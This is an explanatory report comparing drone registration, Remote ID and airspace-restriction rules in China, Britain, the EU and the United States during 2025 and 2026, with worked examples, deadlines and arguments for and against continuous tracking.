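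GB 46761-2025 makes this a common procedure. Code of China's *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025), a draft English translation, defines activation as initialising a drone so that it can fly. The manufacturer's server, or the drone's own system, must first check the owner's registration with the state. The state system returns one of three results: normal, cancelled or no record. When the server makes the check, the manufacturer may activate the drone only if the result is normal.

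The standard also covers products that are sold as toys or model aircraft but perform like drones. It exempts flying toys that weigh less than 250 g, fly no higher than 30 metres and no further than 100 metres, and have no camera. It also exempts model aircraft that cannot hold their height or position automatically, and drones belonging to the police, customs and emergency management departments.

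A deactivated drone must also be unable to fly, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China Releases Mandatory Drone Standards* (2025). This lets an owner sell the drone without remaining responsible for it, since the buyer has to register and activate it again. Liang Feng, an expert interviewed by Qilu Evening News, said deactivation is also a way to prevent misuse. If the authorities could deactivate a drone themselves, they could ground it without finding it, provided it was online to receive the command.

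The activation check happens before the drone's first use, whereas India's NPNT would have required a signed permission for each flight. A failure of the Chinese registry would therefore mainly delay new owners. Activation does not check where the drone is; only the electronic fence does.

### Radio and network at the same time

According to Xinhua's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025), the new rules are meant to settle "who is allowed to fly" and "who is flying". GB 46750-2025 addresses the second question by requiring both broadcast and network Remote ID, whereas the FAA dropped network reporting in 2021 and Britain plans its own hybrid. The drone must send its identity, position, speed and status at least once a second from the moment it is switched on.

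China described the technical design in ICAO's *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China* (2026), a paper for a meeting in Bangkok in July. The broadcast uses unencrypted Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so ordinary phones can receive it, and includes the controller's location. All the information fits into one packet, so a receiver does not have to assemble several messages, as it does with ASTM's F3411. Because the two formats differ, an app written for American drones would need new software to read broadcasts from Chinese ones.

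The network report can come from the drone, its control station or a cloud platform, according to the same paper. A CAAC announcement from March was stricter. According to LexisNexis' *CAAC Requires Newly Manufactured Drones to Be Equipped with Operational Identification Transmission* (2026), it requires the drone to report directly to UOM and does not let the user switch the transmission off.

Sixth Tone's *China Mandates Registration, Real-Time Tracking for Civilian Drones* (2025) reports that the standard also requires a drone to block take-off if its identification system fails. If the system fails in flight, the drone must automatically hover, return or land, whereas American rules leave the landing to the pilot. The drone must also store at least 120 hours of identification data that the owner cannot delete.

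### From purchase to first flight

Suppose someone in Shanghai buys a 700 g camera drone in October 2026. The owner registers it on UOM with proof of identity, the model, the serial number and the intended use, then taps "activate" in the manufacturer's app. The app contacts the manufacturer's server, which checks the serial number with the state registry. If the owner has mistyped the number, the registry finds no record and the drone stays locked. Once the owner corrects it, the check returns a normal result and the server activates the drone.

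The owner then updates the electronic fence and checks the city's map for a place to fly. Flying below 120 metres in a park in a green area requires no application. The drone starts to transmit when the owner switches it on, and the motors start only if the identification system works. During the flight, a police officer nearby can read the broadcast on a phone, and the regulator can follow the drone on UOM.

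If the drone drifts towards a railway station, the geofence must trigger at least a notice or a warning. The owner can ignore it unless the manufacturer has added a block, but the live report will show the drone crossing the boundary, and the authorities will know which registered owner to contact.

### The scale of the system and its deadlines

China told ICAO that it had 3.28 million registered drones and that they had flown more than 45.3 million hours in 2025. That averages about 14 hours per drone, so the required 120 hours of storage would hold more than eight years of an average drone's flights. If every drone had reported once a second while flying, UOM would have received about 163 billion reports that year. Peak traffic matters more for the platform's design. Huanqiu's *民航局发布两项无人机强制性国家标准* gives a maximum of 26,000 drones in the air at once in 2024, which would mean 26,000 reports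 a second.

More than 150 Chinese manufacturers had complied with the identification standard by July 2026. This number is hard to interpret without the total number of manufacturers. Zhao and colleagues counted 16,000 companies in the industry in 2023, but that count includes parts suppliers.

Owners of older drones have 12 months from May 2026 to register them, according to Caixin's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025). Science and Technology Daily reports that manufacturers had 12 months from the identification standard's publication on 31 October 2025 to upgrade drones they had already sold. Some older models can use an add-on module for some of the required functions.

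Another standard, GB 46860-2025, gives each drone a 20-character product code. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a factory-made drone's code identifies the manufacturer, the model and the individual aircraft. Someone who builds a drone from parts must use a code that combines a personal identifier and a serial number. China therefore extends identification to home-built drones, which the EU's product rules and the American production rules do not cover. But the builder still controls the firmware and may never apply for a code.

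| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | New drones need activation and live identification |
| End of October 2026 | Manufacturers' deadline for upgrading drones already sold |
| 1 January 2027 | Product-code standard takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | Grace period for registering existing drones ends |
| 1 May 2029 | All drones within its scope must fully meet the identification standard |
| 1 January 2030 | Existing drones must meet the product-code standard |

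### Shanghai opens a map, Beijing closes the city

City governments publish the local boundaries of controlled airspace, so a drone that is easy to use in one city can be almost useless in another. In Shanghai, which had about 220,000 registered drones at the end of 2025, new rules took effect on 1 February 2026. According to the Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026), pilots of micro, light and small drones could fly over about 46 per cent of the urban area without applying first. The city also banned pilots from disabling identification and set up three public flying areas in parks, where pilots book time slots through an app.

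Shanghai Municipal People's Government's *上海市人民政府关于公布微型轻型小型无人驾驶航空器适飞空域范围的通告* (2026), dated 29 July, cancelled the December 2025 notice and replaced its map, so the 46 per cent figure may no longer apply. A drone with the earlier map could now give the wrong warning while transmitting its position correctly.

Beijing made its whole territory controlled airspace in August 2025 (Yang, *Beijing designated as controlled airspace for drones*, 2025). On 1 May 2026, the day the national standards took effect, it banned drone sales and rentals, the first blanket ban in a Chinese city (Caixin, *Beijing to Impose Sweeping Drone Sales Ban From May 1*, 2026). The rules also forbid people to bring drones or their core components into Beijing.

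According to AFP's *China to ban drone sales in capital over security fears* (2026), owners who had registered their drones before May may still carry them in and out of Beijing, but they had three months to register with the local police as well. UAS Vision's *Beijing Bans Drone Sales as Rest of World Buys Chinese Drones* reports that a storage site inside the Sixth Ring Road, which is 15 to 20 miles (24 to 32 km) from the centre, may hold no more than three drones or ten core components. Universities, research institutions and public safety bodies can get exceptions.

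Unmanned Airspace reported that a city official justified the rules by citing the capital's greater security risks. Beijing evidently did not think activation and live tracking were enough to address those risks. A tracked drone can still carry out an attack or photograph a secret site before anyone reaches the pilot. A ban on sales also covers drones whose owners might later replace the firmware. Lizzi Lee, an analyst quoted by UAS Vision, doubted that the rest of the country would copy the Beijing rules exactly, but thought parts of them could influence national policy.

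### Cost and reliability

Qiao Shanxun, an aviation security specialist, told Sixth Tone that the standards would put pressure on makers of cheap, toy-grade drones and concentrate the industry in larger companies. Liang said in Qilu Evening News that DJI and other large manufacturers could already trace flights, but smaller ones would need the transition period to improve their equipment.

The add-on modules weigh less than 35 g, according to ICAO. A 35 g module would raise a 249 g drone's weight by 14 per cent and shorten its flights. A small farm-drone company may find it easier to accept the extra weight than to pay to connect its servers to the state's.

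Mobile coverage could be a bigger problem. If a missing signal counts as an identification failure, a drone could not take off in a remote valley. If it does not, the regulator loses live tracking there and must rely on stored data or a nearby receiver. The fixed receivers in China's paper have a range of more than 3 km in good conditions, so covering the countryside would take many of them.

Some standard-setters also worry that manufacturers may not report everything. In a draft voluntary standard from April 2026, HZAS (2026), a Chinese association, proposes that manufacturers' drones report within five seconds when they switch on, take off, land or disconnect. The draft encourages phone companies to inspect network traffic and compare their logs with the manufacturers' records. This could expose missing reports, but it would also involve phone companies in monitoring pilots.

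### For and against continuous tracking

The main advantage of network reporting is that authorities can track a drone without being near it. American police must be within radio range and then look up the owner, while a Chinese regulator with access to UOM can see a reporting drone anywhere it has a connection. Live positions could also help keep drones away from each other and from crewed aircraft, and China told ICAO that it would study using this data in air traffic control.

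Requiring drones to both broadcast and report to UOM can help expose forgeries. If someone replays a recorded broadcast elsewhere, UOM should have no matching report from that place, so the forger would have to fake that too. After the transition ends in 2029, a drone that sends no signal will also be more suspicious in China than in the United States, because few drones will be exempt.

The objection is that the state acquires a record of where millions of named people fly and where they stand while flying. The American court that upheld Remote ID in 2022 stressed that the FAA had no plans to log the broadcasts. China's system collects the data centrally, and the Interim Regulations provide for the aviation, police and industry authorities to share drone information through a common platform. The authorities must keep this information secure, but a journalist filming a protest would have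 as much reason to fear its lawful users as a leak. The unencrypted broadcast also exposes the pilot to strangers.

This loss of privacy falls mainly on people who comply. Sixth Tone reports that some pilots buy fake flight approvals and others alter their drones to get round no-fly zones. A blogger told Qilu Evening News of illegal flights at up to 8,000 metres near Zhongshan, where almost 100 airliners had passed within 5 km of the launch point on the same day. The pilots had shown altered DJI unlocking certificates, with different dates but the same tracking code. An altered image cannot unlock firmware, so they had presumably removed the height limit some other way. Someone who can do that may also be able to disable the transmitter, although Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones* (2025) reports that the new standard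 requires protection against tampering.

Owners' published complaints mostly concern permission. Steven Wang, a student in Beijing, told CNN that he had to apply for every flight, and that waits were getting longer and the reasons for refusal vaguer. The same report, *China was the birthplace of recreational drones* (Symons, He and Zhou), also quotes Zoe Zhao, who bought a drone just before the ban and thought stricter rules could curb illegal behaviour. Two owners are a tiny sample, and people in China may be reluctant to criticise state surveillance to a foreign broadcaster.

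### Violations since May 2026

China does not appear to have published figures comparing violations before and after 1 May 2026. In its paper for ICAO, it gives figures for drones, flight hours and manufacturers, but not for illegal flights or collisions. Registrations rose from about 2.1 million at the end of 2024 to 3.28 million in 2025, before the new standards took effect, so this growth is not evidence that the standards work.

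UOM should make some violations easy to count, since live reports show when a drone enters controlled airspace, but the count would miss drones that do not report. If recorded violations fell, researchers would need independent radar or radio detections to tell whether pilots were obeying the rules or switching off their transmitters.

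## Britain and the European Union turn to take-off locks, 2025 and 2026

On 20 October 2025, eleven days before China published its identification standard, the British government signed regulations that will also make a drone's take-off depend on Remote ID. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. The European Union is considering a stricter rule that would keep a drone on the ground until someone entered an operator number, but it could not take effect before mid-2028.

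### The British duties by date and class

The regulations, SI 2025/1106, amend the two EU drone regulations that Britain kept after Brexit. According to the UK Parliament's *Unmanned Aircraft (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), they followed the negative procedure, so they could become law without a vote. They rename the class marks from C0–C6 to UK0–UK6 and remove drones under 100 g from the product rules, whether or not they are toys.

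The CAA gives two starting dates for Remote ID, and the lock begins on the second:

| Drone | Must use Remote ID from | Take-off lock in new models from |
|---|---|---|
| UK1, UK2, UK3 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2028 |
| UK5, UK6 | 1 January 2026 | None listed |
| UK0 with a camera, 100 g or more | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| UK4 (model aircraft), unless exempt | 1 January 2028 | None listed |
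| Home-built or without a class mark, with a camera, 100 g or more | 1 January 2028 | None listed |

The last column follows EU Drone Port's *SI 2025/1106 Unpacked*, a commercial guide for manufacturers. The government's *Explanatory Note* is less specific and mentions only additional requirements on serial numbers, Remote ID and geo-awareness for UK0 to UK4 from 2028. The guide contains at least one oversight. It treats a C2 mark as having no status for British flights that need a UK2 drone, but the Countryside Alliance, a rural campaign group, tells owners they can fly a C-marked drone as its British equivalent until 31 December 2027. Manufacturers should therefore check the guide's account of the lock against the regulations.

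According to the guide, the lock must prevent take-off unless Remote ID is working and switched on, which is close to the American take-off condition. The British broadcast also includes the operator's registration number, but the guide does not make clear whether a transmitter counts as working if nobody has entered the number.

Suppose a company sells a 700 g camera drone with a UK1 mark in 2026 and again in 2028. Both buyers must fly with Remote ID on. If it is off, the 2026 drone's motors may still start, but the 2028 drone must stay on the ground. Someone who flies a home-built drone in 2028 must also broadcast Remote ID, but no manufacturer will have had to install a take-off lock.

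Owners of older drones may need to modify them. In *Class Marks*, a thread on a British hobbyist forum, one owner concluded that the Remote ID proposal gave a DJI Flip "a 3 year shelf life". That estimate may be too pessimistic, since a firmware update could be enough if the drone already has suitable radio equipment.

Flying without required Remote ID may be a criminal offence. In December 2025 the House of Lords considered companion regulations on offences and penalties, which largely copied the existing penalties, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Lord Moylan, speaking for the Conservative opposition, broadly supported the regulations.

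The government did not produce a full impact assessment for SI 2025/1106 because it expected no significant effect on businesses, charities or public bodies. It did produce a shorter assessment of the Remote ID and geo-awareness requirements. According to DroneXL, Britain's 100 g threshold brought about half a million pilots into the country's registration and testing system.

### Why the CAA wants both kinds of Remote ID

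The CAA regards broadcast Remote ID as temporary. In the long term, it wants a hybrid system in which drones also report over the internet to a central service. The Department for Transport and the security bodies it works with share this aim, according to the CAA's *Remote ID in the UK* (2025), a factsheet for drone owners.

A central service would let authorised users follow drones beyond radio range, as China's does. The two methods can also back each other up. A drone in a valley without mobile coverage would still broadcast to people nearby, and one too far from any receiver could still report online.

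The CAA expects the hybrid system to have little effect on lawful operators. That may be optimistic, because network reporting needs a constant connection. The FAA dropped it in 2021, partly because of poor rural coverage. The effect would depend largely on whether the take-off lock required both a network connection and a working broadcast, or only the broadcast.

Privacy is also unsettled. The CAA argues that today's broadcasts carry limited risk because they are short-range and do not go into a public database. The broadcasts do not reveal a name, and only certain CAA employees can see the register. A central service would remove at least the short-range limit, and the CAA acknowledges that such a service raises different data protection questions.

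Some pilots already fear theft or confrontation. The CAA answers that the broadcast creates no new risk, because hobby pilots must keep their drones in sight and someone who sees a drone can often find its pilot by eye. It adds that bystanders can take a complaint to the pilot instead of reacting unpredictably to the drone. But the signal can also reveal pilots who are hard to spot. If a pilot is sitting in a parked car 300 metres away, a phone can show an angry neighbour which car to approach.

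The CAA has not set a date for the hybrid system, so Britain is starting with the method the United States chose while planning one closer to China's.

### Airport closures and the EU's Action Plan

In late 2025, reported drone sightings disrupted airports across Europe. Munich closed twice in two days, Copenhagen and Oslo closed for hours, and Belgium had repeated closures in November, according to DroneXL. Drones also reportedly flew over military bases and near nuclear sites. In *EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats*, Delany (2026) links the political response to fears of Russia.

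As at Gatwick in 2018, it is uncertain how many of these reports involved drones. DroneXL says many people had mistaken planes and stars for drones. In *Paranoia in the EU*, an opinion column, the model aircraft enthusiast Simpson (2026) says that virtually all the reports have been debunked, but he gives no figures. He argues that spies who flew drones at night to avoid being seen would hardly fit lights to them. This is a reason to doubt witnesses who saw only lights, but it does not rule out unlit drones detected by radar.

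The European Commission treated the threat as real. On 11 February 2026 it published a plan that covers everything from detection equipment to drone factories. The part on consumer drones is short, and its commitments vary in strength:

| Measure | What the Commission promised |
|---|---|
| Registration and Remote ID for all drones above 100 g | To propose it |
| A stronger link between registration and whether a drone can be used | To propose it |
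| Geo-awareness for all drones above 100 g | A "possible extension" |
| Geofencing | To assess the technical conditions |

The European Commission explains in its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) that the second measure is meant to prevent the use of drones that nobody can identify, an aim that led to the EU's proposed take-off lock.

The wording on geofencing is much weaker. The Commission will study functions that could keep "compliant drones from unintentionally entering" sensitive areas, so it does not present geofencing as a defence against attackers. It also promises to give operators of critical infrastructure non-binding advice on geofencing and to help member states improve their digital maps of restricted zones. DroneXL (2026) overstated the commitment when it reported that the plan called for additional geofencing requirements.

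The Commission wanted the reforms ready by the third quarter of 2026, according to DroneLife (2026). In July the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises EU institutions, backed the plan's aims by 214 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The EESC's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) states that the measures must be proportionate and respect privacy, and calls for an assessment of their cost to smaller operators.

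### EASA's draft rules for consumer drones

EASA turned the plan into draft law as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2026-103. It circulated the text to industry and discussed it at a workshop in Cologne before the summer break. DroneXL reports that a drone with Remote ID would be unable to take off until someone entered a valid operator registration number. Drones sold in the EU can currently take off without one. Pilots of camera drones between 100 and 250 g would also have to take a basic online theory course.

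EASA published its proposals on 18 September 2026, according to *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), an article on the French drone site Helicomicro. The proposals would require drones in classes C0 to C4 to have Remote ID and a tool for checking consistency. This tool may work like the check that C1 drones already run on operator numbers. A take-off lock would need such a check, but the check alone would not stop the motors from starting.

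The registration change is smaller than it looks, because EASA already requires most operators of camera drones to register, whatever the drone weighs. The draft would base registration on weight instead of on whether the drone has a camera, so the owner of a 90 g camera drone might no longer have to register, even though the drone could still photograph a military base. For the popular 249 g models, the bigger changes are compulsory training, Remote ID and the lock.

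One proposal would relax the rules for C0 drones by letting manufacturers offer a height limit that the pilot can change, for example when flying up a hillside. The pilot would still be responsible for staying within the legal height above the ground.

Existing C0 and C1 drones could stay in the open category without the new equipment if they had been on the market at least 12 months before the amendments took effect. Britain, by contrast, will require Remote ID on older camera drones of 100 g or more from 2028.

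Home-built drones would face stricter rules. To stay in the open category, one weighing between 100 and 250 g would need Remote ID and the consistency check, and the pilot could not fly it faster than 19 metres per second (68 km/h). Model aircraft in class C4 would also need Remote ID.

Simpson warns that the speed limit would rule out pylon racing, jet models and some gliders. He also points out that a free-flight model may carry no electronics. A take-off lock makes little sense for such an aircraft. A hand-thrown glider, for example, has no motor to disable and no computer to run the lock. Simpson also claims that models would need technology to prevent flight near airports, but the Action Plan raises only a possible extension of warnings and a study of geofencing.

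The draft also relaxes some rules for professional operators. For example, more of them could declare that they meet a standard scenario instead of applying for individual approval. DroneXL supports these changes but objects to the new burdens on hobbyists.

Simpson was still describing the rules as proposals on 3 December 2026. According to DroneXL, the first changes would take effect from mid-2028. Although the Commission had called the need for stronger security urgent, the full framework would operate no earlier than 2031 on that timetable, at least five years after the airport closures that prompted it.

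### What makes an operator number valid

How effective the EU lock could be depends on how a drone checks the number. The simplest check works offline. If one character in the number is calculated from the others, the software can repeat the calculation and catch most typing errors. But if that character can be any of 36 letters and digits, an invented number has about a 1 in 36 chance of passing, so someone who kept guessing would soon find one that worked. A number borrowed from a friend would also pass.

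An online check against the national register could reject invented and cancelled numbers. It would also need a mobile signal at each take-off, unless the drone could rely on an earlier check, like the one China requires at activation.

If the seller of a second-hand drone leaves their operator number in it, the number will still be valid when the buyer takes off, and the broadcast will lead the police to the seller. Neither an offline nor an online check of the number would catch this. Deactivation by the seller, as in China, is one answer. The EU could instead require manufacturers to provide a reset that deletes the number, but this would work only if sellers remembered to use it.

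The register must also be reliable. Fred reports that EASA wants states to verify operators' identities before registering them, for instance through an electronic identity card or a bank. Otherwise, someone could obtain a genuine number under a false name, and it would pass even an online check. Owners also need a remedy if someone else uses their number, and Britain's CAA already offers a new one to anyone who thinks their Remote ID has been stolen.

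### A lighter drone for Japan

Manufacturers redesign their products to fall below weight thresholds. In 2019, when Japan's aviation law exempted aircraft under 200 g, DJI made a version of the Mavic Mini for Japan that weighed 199 g, against 249 g elsewhere, because it had a smaller 1,100 mAh battery. A DJI representative confirmed that the company made this version to get under the limit, DroneXL reports. Japan has since lowered its threshold towards 100 g.

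Manufacturers could not get today's small camera drones under a 100 g threshold just by fitting a new battery. Going from 249 to 99 g would mean cutting 60 per cent of the weight, compared with the 20 per cent cut needed to go from 249 to 199 g. Manufacturers would have to design a much smaller aircraft, probably with a simpler camera and less resistance to wind, or accept the rules.

If they accepted the rules, they would also have less reason to stop at 249 g. A buyer who must take the course and broadcast anyway may prefer a 400 g drone with a larger battery. In the EU, the right to fly C0 drones over people would still be a reason to choose the lighter model. But the new threshold could lead buyers who care little about that right to choose heavier drones, which do more damage when they fall.

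### Would identification expose hostile operators?

The main objection to the EU plan is that the people who alarmed Europe in 2025 will ignore it. DroneXL gives the example of a state-backed crew that launches reconnaissance drones from a tanker 70 nautical miles (130 km) offshore. Such a crew will not enter a valid operator number. It can use a military drone, alter the firmware or build an aircraft without a lock.

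This is a strong argument against presenting registration as a defence against Russia. But the Commission also lists criminals and negligent individuals as threats, and notes that even a basic shop-bought drone can reach a strategic site with little effort. A lock could stop someone from flying an ordinary new drone without registering. A petty criminal might still find an older drone or borrow a registration number, but that takes some planning, and a borrowed number gives the police a lead.

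Supporters of identification can also argue, as the FAA did in 2021, that it makes the drones that do not broadcast stand out. This works better when more harmless pilots broadcast. Suppose an airport's radar detects 105 drones in a month, 100 flown by harmless pilots and 5 by hostile ones who never broadcast. If 60 of the harmless drones broadcast, the police have 45 silent drones to investigate, and 11 per cent of them are hostile. If wider rules and a take-off lock raise the number broadcasting to 95, only 10 drones are silent, and half of them are hostile.

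The benefit shrinks if many reports are mistaken, because a star or a distant airliner sends no Remote ID either. With 20 such reports in the same month, the police would have 30 objects without Remote ID to investigate after the change, and 17 per cent of them would be hostile instead of 50 per cent. The identification rules would therefore need to come with better detection equipment, and the Action Plan includes measures to improve it.

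The lock also would not stop a hostile pilot from sending a copied identity with a separate transmitter. Police who sorted drones only by whether they were broadcasting would class that pilot's drone as harmless.

The EU's treatment of older drones would delay the benefit further. As long as large numbers of exempt C0 drones remain in use, there will often be an innocent explanation for a drone that isn't broadcasting identification. In Britain, a missing signal should become suspicious sooner, provided that owners of older drones comply in 2028.

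DroneXL argues that Britain's lower threshold has not made its skies measurably safer, but cites no measurements. In 2026, British owners of unmarked drones between 100 and 250 g had to register but did not yet have to broadcast, so data from that year cannot show whether identifying these drones helps the police.

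## The United States restricts more places, 2025 and 2026

The United States moved to close more airspace to drones, while Britain and the European Union planned locks for drones without working identification. On 6 May 2026 the FAA proposed letting prisons, power plants and other fixed sites apply for a ban on most drone flights over their land. The government also used temporary restrictions to keep drones away from World Cup stadiums and, starting in October, the Mexican border. None of these measures requires a drone's software to stop a flight.

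### An order from 2016

Congress ordered the application process in section 2209 of an act of 15 July 2016 and allowed 180 days to set it up. The FAA missed that deadline and two later ones. Congress added railways to the list of eligible sites in 2018 and state prisons in 2024, when it also removed a category for other places that might need protection. In June 2025 a presidential order called for a final rule as soon as practicable. More than two dozen states have passed their own restrictions, according to Crenshaw (2026), who commented on the proposal for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

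### What a site would get

The FAA's *Designation-Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026) describes the new restriction as a "virtual no trespassing sign". The restriction would not put a physical or electronic barrier around the site or give the owner any new power to interfere with a drone.

The restricted area could not extend beyond the site's property line or, normally, above 400 ft (122 metres). If the tallest structure exceeded 300 ft, the FAA would set the ceiling by adding 100 ft to the structure's height and rounding up to the next 50 ft. A 310 ft chimney would give the whole restricted area a ceiling of 450 ft. The restriction would apply around the clock, either all year or for one season of up to 290 days, and would expire within five years unless the site renewed it.

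These zones are small because they end at the property line. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would reach a building 150 metres inside the boundary ten seconds after crossing it, and a drone filming from just outside would not break the restriction. The FAA has asked whether some sites need a wider zone.

A standard restriction would still allow several kinds of authorised flight. Under a special restriction, meant for places that face a credible threat, the agency responsible for the site could fly there, but any other operator would need permission from both that agency and the FAA. These restrictions would mainly cover military and federal security sites, although the FAA mentions state prisons as possible candidates. Violating either kind could bring a civil penalty, and violating a special restriction could also lead to criminal charges.

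### Which sites qualify

The proposal covers the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, from dams to data centres. The FAA has not yet written criteria for water or food. These are some of its proposed thresholds:

| Site | Threshold |
|---|---|
| State prison | Mainly holds people convicted of serious crimes (felonies) |
| Other prison or jail | Room for at least 500 inmates |
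| Power plant | At least 500 megawatts |
| Oil refinery | At least 100,000 barrels a day |
| Amusement park or similar | At least 2.5 million visitors a year, open 120 days, mainly outdoors |
| Hospital | Top-level trauma centre with a helipad |
| Road bridge or tunnel | At least 50,000 vehicles a day and half a mile (0.8 km) long |

An applicant whose site meets its threshold must also prove that the site needs the restriction. The applicant describes drone flights over the site in the past 24 months, if it has records, and explains what a drone could exploit and what harm would follow. It must already control access on the ground and employ security staff. It must also consider the site's neighbours. For example, if a hospital sends blood by drone across the site, the applicant should state what a detour would cost. The FAA could still refuse a site that met every requirement.

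Federal agencies have identified about 125,000 sites that may be a high priority. For its cost estimate, the FAA assumes it will receive applications for 9,159 of them over five years, or about seven every working day. Each application that passes the first review would need its own public notice and a comment period of at least 30 days. The agency plans to decide within 90 days of an application but expects many delays.

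### Remote ID on both sides

Every protected site would have to be able to receive broadcast Remote ID, with its own equipment or through a contractor. The FAA estimates that a receiver would cost $2,800 plus $1,000 a year, and that the application would cost $5,000 to $10,000. Over five years, these costs would total roughly $13,000 to $18,000 per site.

Drones that cross a standard zone would have to broadcast Remote ID. The FAA would admit commercial pilots with a Part 107 certificate, government agencies, certified delivery and crop-spraying companies, and operators approved under its planned BVLOS rule, Part 108. DroneXL (2026) pointed out that hobbyists are not on the list. The FAA explains that the pilots and companies it would admit have already passed safety and security checks.

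These operators would have to cross in the shortest practicable time and notify the site and the FAA beforehand. The notice would include the drone's Remote ID serial number and a phone number for the pilot. The site could not refuse the flight, but a guard could compare the serial number shown on the receiver with those in the notices. A match would suggest an authorised flight, and an unknown number would be a reason to call the police. Because ordinary Remote ID messages carry no digital signature, someone who copied a serial number from a notified drone could pass this check.

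The FAA also asks whether sites should have to store the broadcasts, and its cost estimate is already based on equipment that can store them. If thousands of sites kept records of where pilots stood, a future privacy challenge would have stronger grounds than Brennan's did in 2022, especially if the government ran the sites or collected the records.

### A prison applies and a pilot crosses

Suppose a state prison in Georgia applies, and its log shows 40 unexplained drone flights in 24 months. The state's prison department reported three drone sightings between 2013 and 2016, but 300 in 2018. The prison explains in its application that drones could drop drugs, phones or weapons into the yard, and that guards would search the yard and call the police after each incursion. If a power company has a right of way across the land, the company must join the application because the FAA would count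 it as one of the site's proprietors.

The prison may have trouble meeting the draft rule's requirement to show that damage or disruption at the site would have a debilitating effect on a region or the whole country. A smuggled phone is very unlikely to have that effect. However, Congress specifically named state prisons, and the draft lets the FAA make exceptions.

If the FAA approved a standard restriction up to 400 ft over a prison, a commercial pilot could still fly directly across the prison land to survey a road on the far side, after sending the notice and checking that Remote ID is working. Crossing 600 metres of prison land at 10 metres per second would take a minute. The same flight would be illegal if the pilot made it for fun.

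That night, another drone crosses the fence without broadcasting. The receiver shows nothing, but a guard hears the motors. Before the restriction, this could have been a 249 g drone on a hobby flight that federal rules allowed. Now the guard can be almost certain that the flight is unauthorised. This helps the prison only if someone notices the drone.

### Comments for and against

The FAA concedes that a restriction "would not necessarily deter" pilots who knowingly break the rules, and it has no data on how much the rule would reduce the risk. It expects careful pilots to stay away, which would leave police fewer drones to investigate.

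Vertical Aviation International (2026), a trade association for helicopter and drone businesses, doubts that this justifies the burden. A site would have to disclose sensitive information, buy a receiver and still accept most commercial flights. The association also fears that a public list of protected sites would help attackers choose targets. Its strongest point is that a message to a site manager does not by itself keep a drone away from an ambulance helicopter. It therefore wants operators to agree on heights, times and a way to resolve conflicts.

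Crenshaw supports the rule but wants less paperwork. He argues that a company making thousands of flights a day could not sensibly file a notice for each crossing, so it should be able to file one standing notice for a whole area. He also wants notices to go through LAANC or an equivalent, and sees network Remote ID as a better long-term way to track authorised drones. Standing notices would be hard to combine with the flight-by-flight coordination that the helicopter operators want. Crenshaw suggests requiring individual notices only at higher-risk sites, and sites with regular helicopter traffic could reasonably be among them.

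The chemical industry welcomed the proposal, while AUVSI, a drone industry association, stressed the need for access for inspection, farming and other commercial work (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*). APTA, which represents public transport operators, asked the FAA to make more transit sites eligible (APTA, 2026).

The FAA extended the comment deadline from 6 July to 5 August after the New York attorney general's office asked for more time. The end of the comment period is the last confirmed step, so the rule was probably still a proposal in early December 2026. The 2024 act gives the FAA until September 2027 to finish the rule.

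### The World Cup

For stadiums and other short events, the FAA relies on temporary flight restrictions. Many people ignored or never saw these restrictions during the 2026 World Cup, which opened on 11 June. Federal authorities had seized more than 300 drones near American stadiums by 24 June, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026), and more than 500 by 2 July, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). Seizures averaged about 23 a day up to 24 June and 25 a day from then to 2 July, so the early publicity did not visibly slow them. Pilots risked fines of up to $100,000, according to Anschutz's *A 'Shocking' Number Of Drones Were Seized Flying Near World Cup Stadiums* (2026).

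There is no reliable national figure for arrests. Crenshaw mentions arrests but gives no number. The number of seizures is also a poor measure of illegal flights, because it depends on how many officers were looking and because officers took some of the drones from people on the ground.

In *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, Skores (2026) reported that a 26-year-old Texan faces charges for allegedly flying a DJI Mavic 3 in restricted airspace in Houston on the opening day. He was trying to film a church, which suggests an ordinary mistake. A geofence with current data might have stopped him, but DJI's American software now only warns pilots.

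The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, lets state and local police and prison authorities track drones that pose a credible threat to certain places and events, and stop them if necessary. Previously, only a few federal departments had this power. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only approved equipment.

### The Mexican border

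On 16 October 2026 the FAA banned unauthorised drone flights within one nautical mile (1.85 km) north of the Mexican border, from the ground to 400 ft. Officials said the ban would help counter drug cartels' drones and protect government personnel (Ryan, 2026, *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border*). The restriction is formally temporary, but the announcement gave no end date.

The border is about 3,145 km long, so the strip covers roughly 5,800 square km, including city neighbourhoods as well as desert. Unlike the proposed facility zones, it includes land whose owners did not ask for a restriction. A homeowner inside the strip needs authorisation to photograph a roof with a drone.

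The ban should make unexplained drones easier to recognise as suspicious, but it would not prevent every mistake. Near Fort Hancock in Texas, the military shot down a drone by mistake in February. It belonged to a government agency, Customs and Border Protection, so a ban on unauthorised flights would not have kept it away.

### More zones, but only warnings

DJI replaced its American flight blocks with warnings in 2025, so a new restriction works on most consumer drones only if the map shows it correctly and the pilot obeys it. The FAA would show the facility zones on a public website, and manufacturers could choose to load them into their software. Crenshaw wants the final rule to guarantee that the data is provided in a standard, machine-readable format. Accuracy would matter more than it does around airports because the zones are so small. An error of 50 metres at the edge of a refinery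 could leave storage tanks outside the warning area.

A simple geofence would block the certified pilots whom the FAA wants to admit. The agency is considering a list of approved drone serial numbers that sites could check. In principle, manufacturers could use the same list to unlock geofences for those drones, but the proposal does not include this. Vertical Aviation International would oppose any requirement for manufacturers to install geofencing. It is unclear whether any bill now before Congress would impose one.

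Much of the work therefore falls to the police. They can gather at a stadium for the few hours around a match, but a power plant with a five-year restriction needs someone who can respond at any hour, all year. The proposal provides no extra officers.

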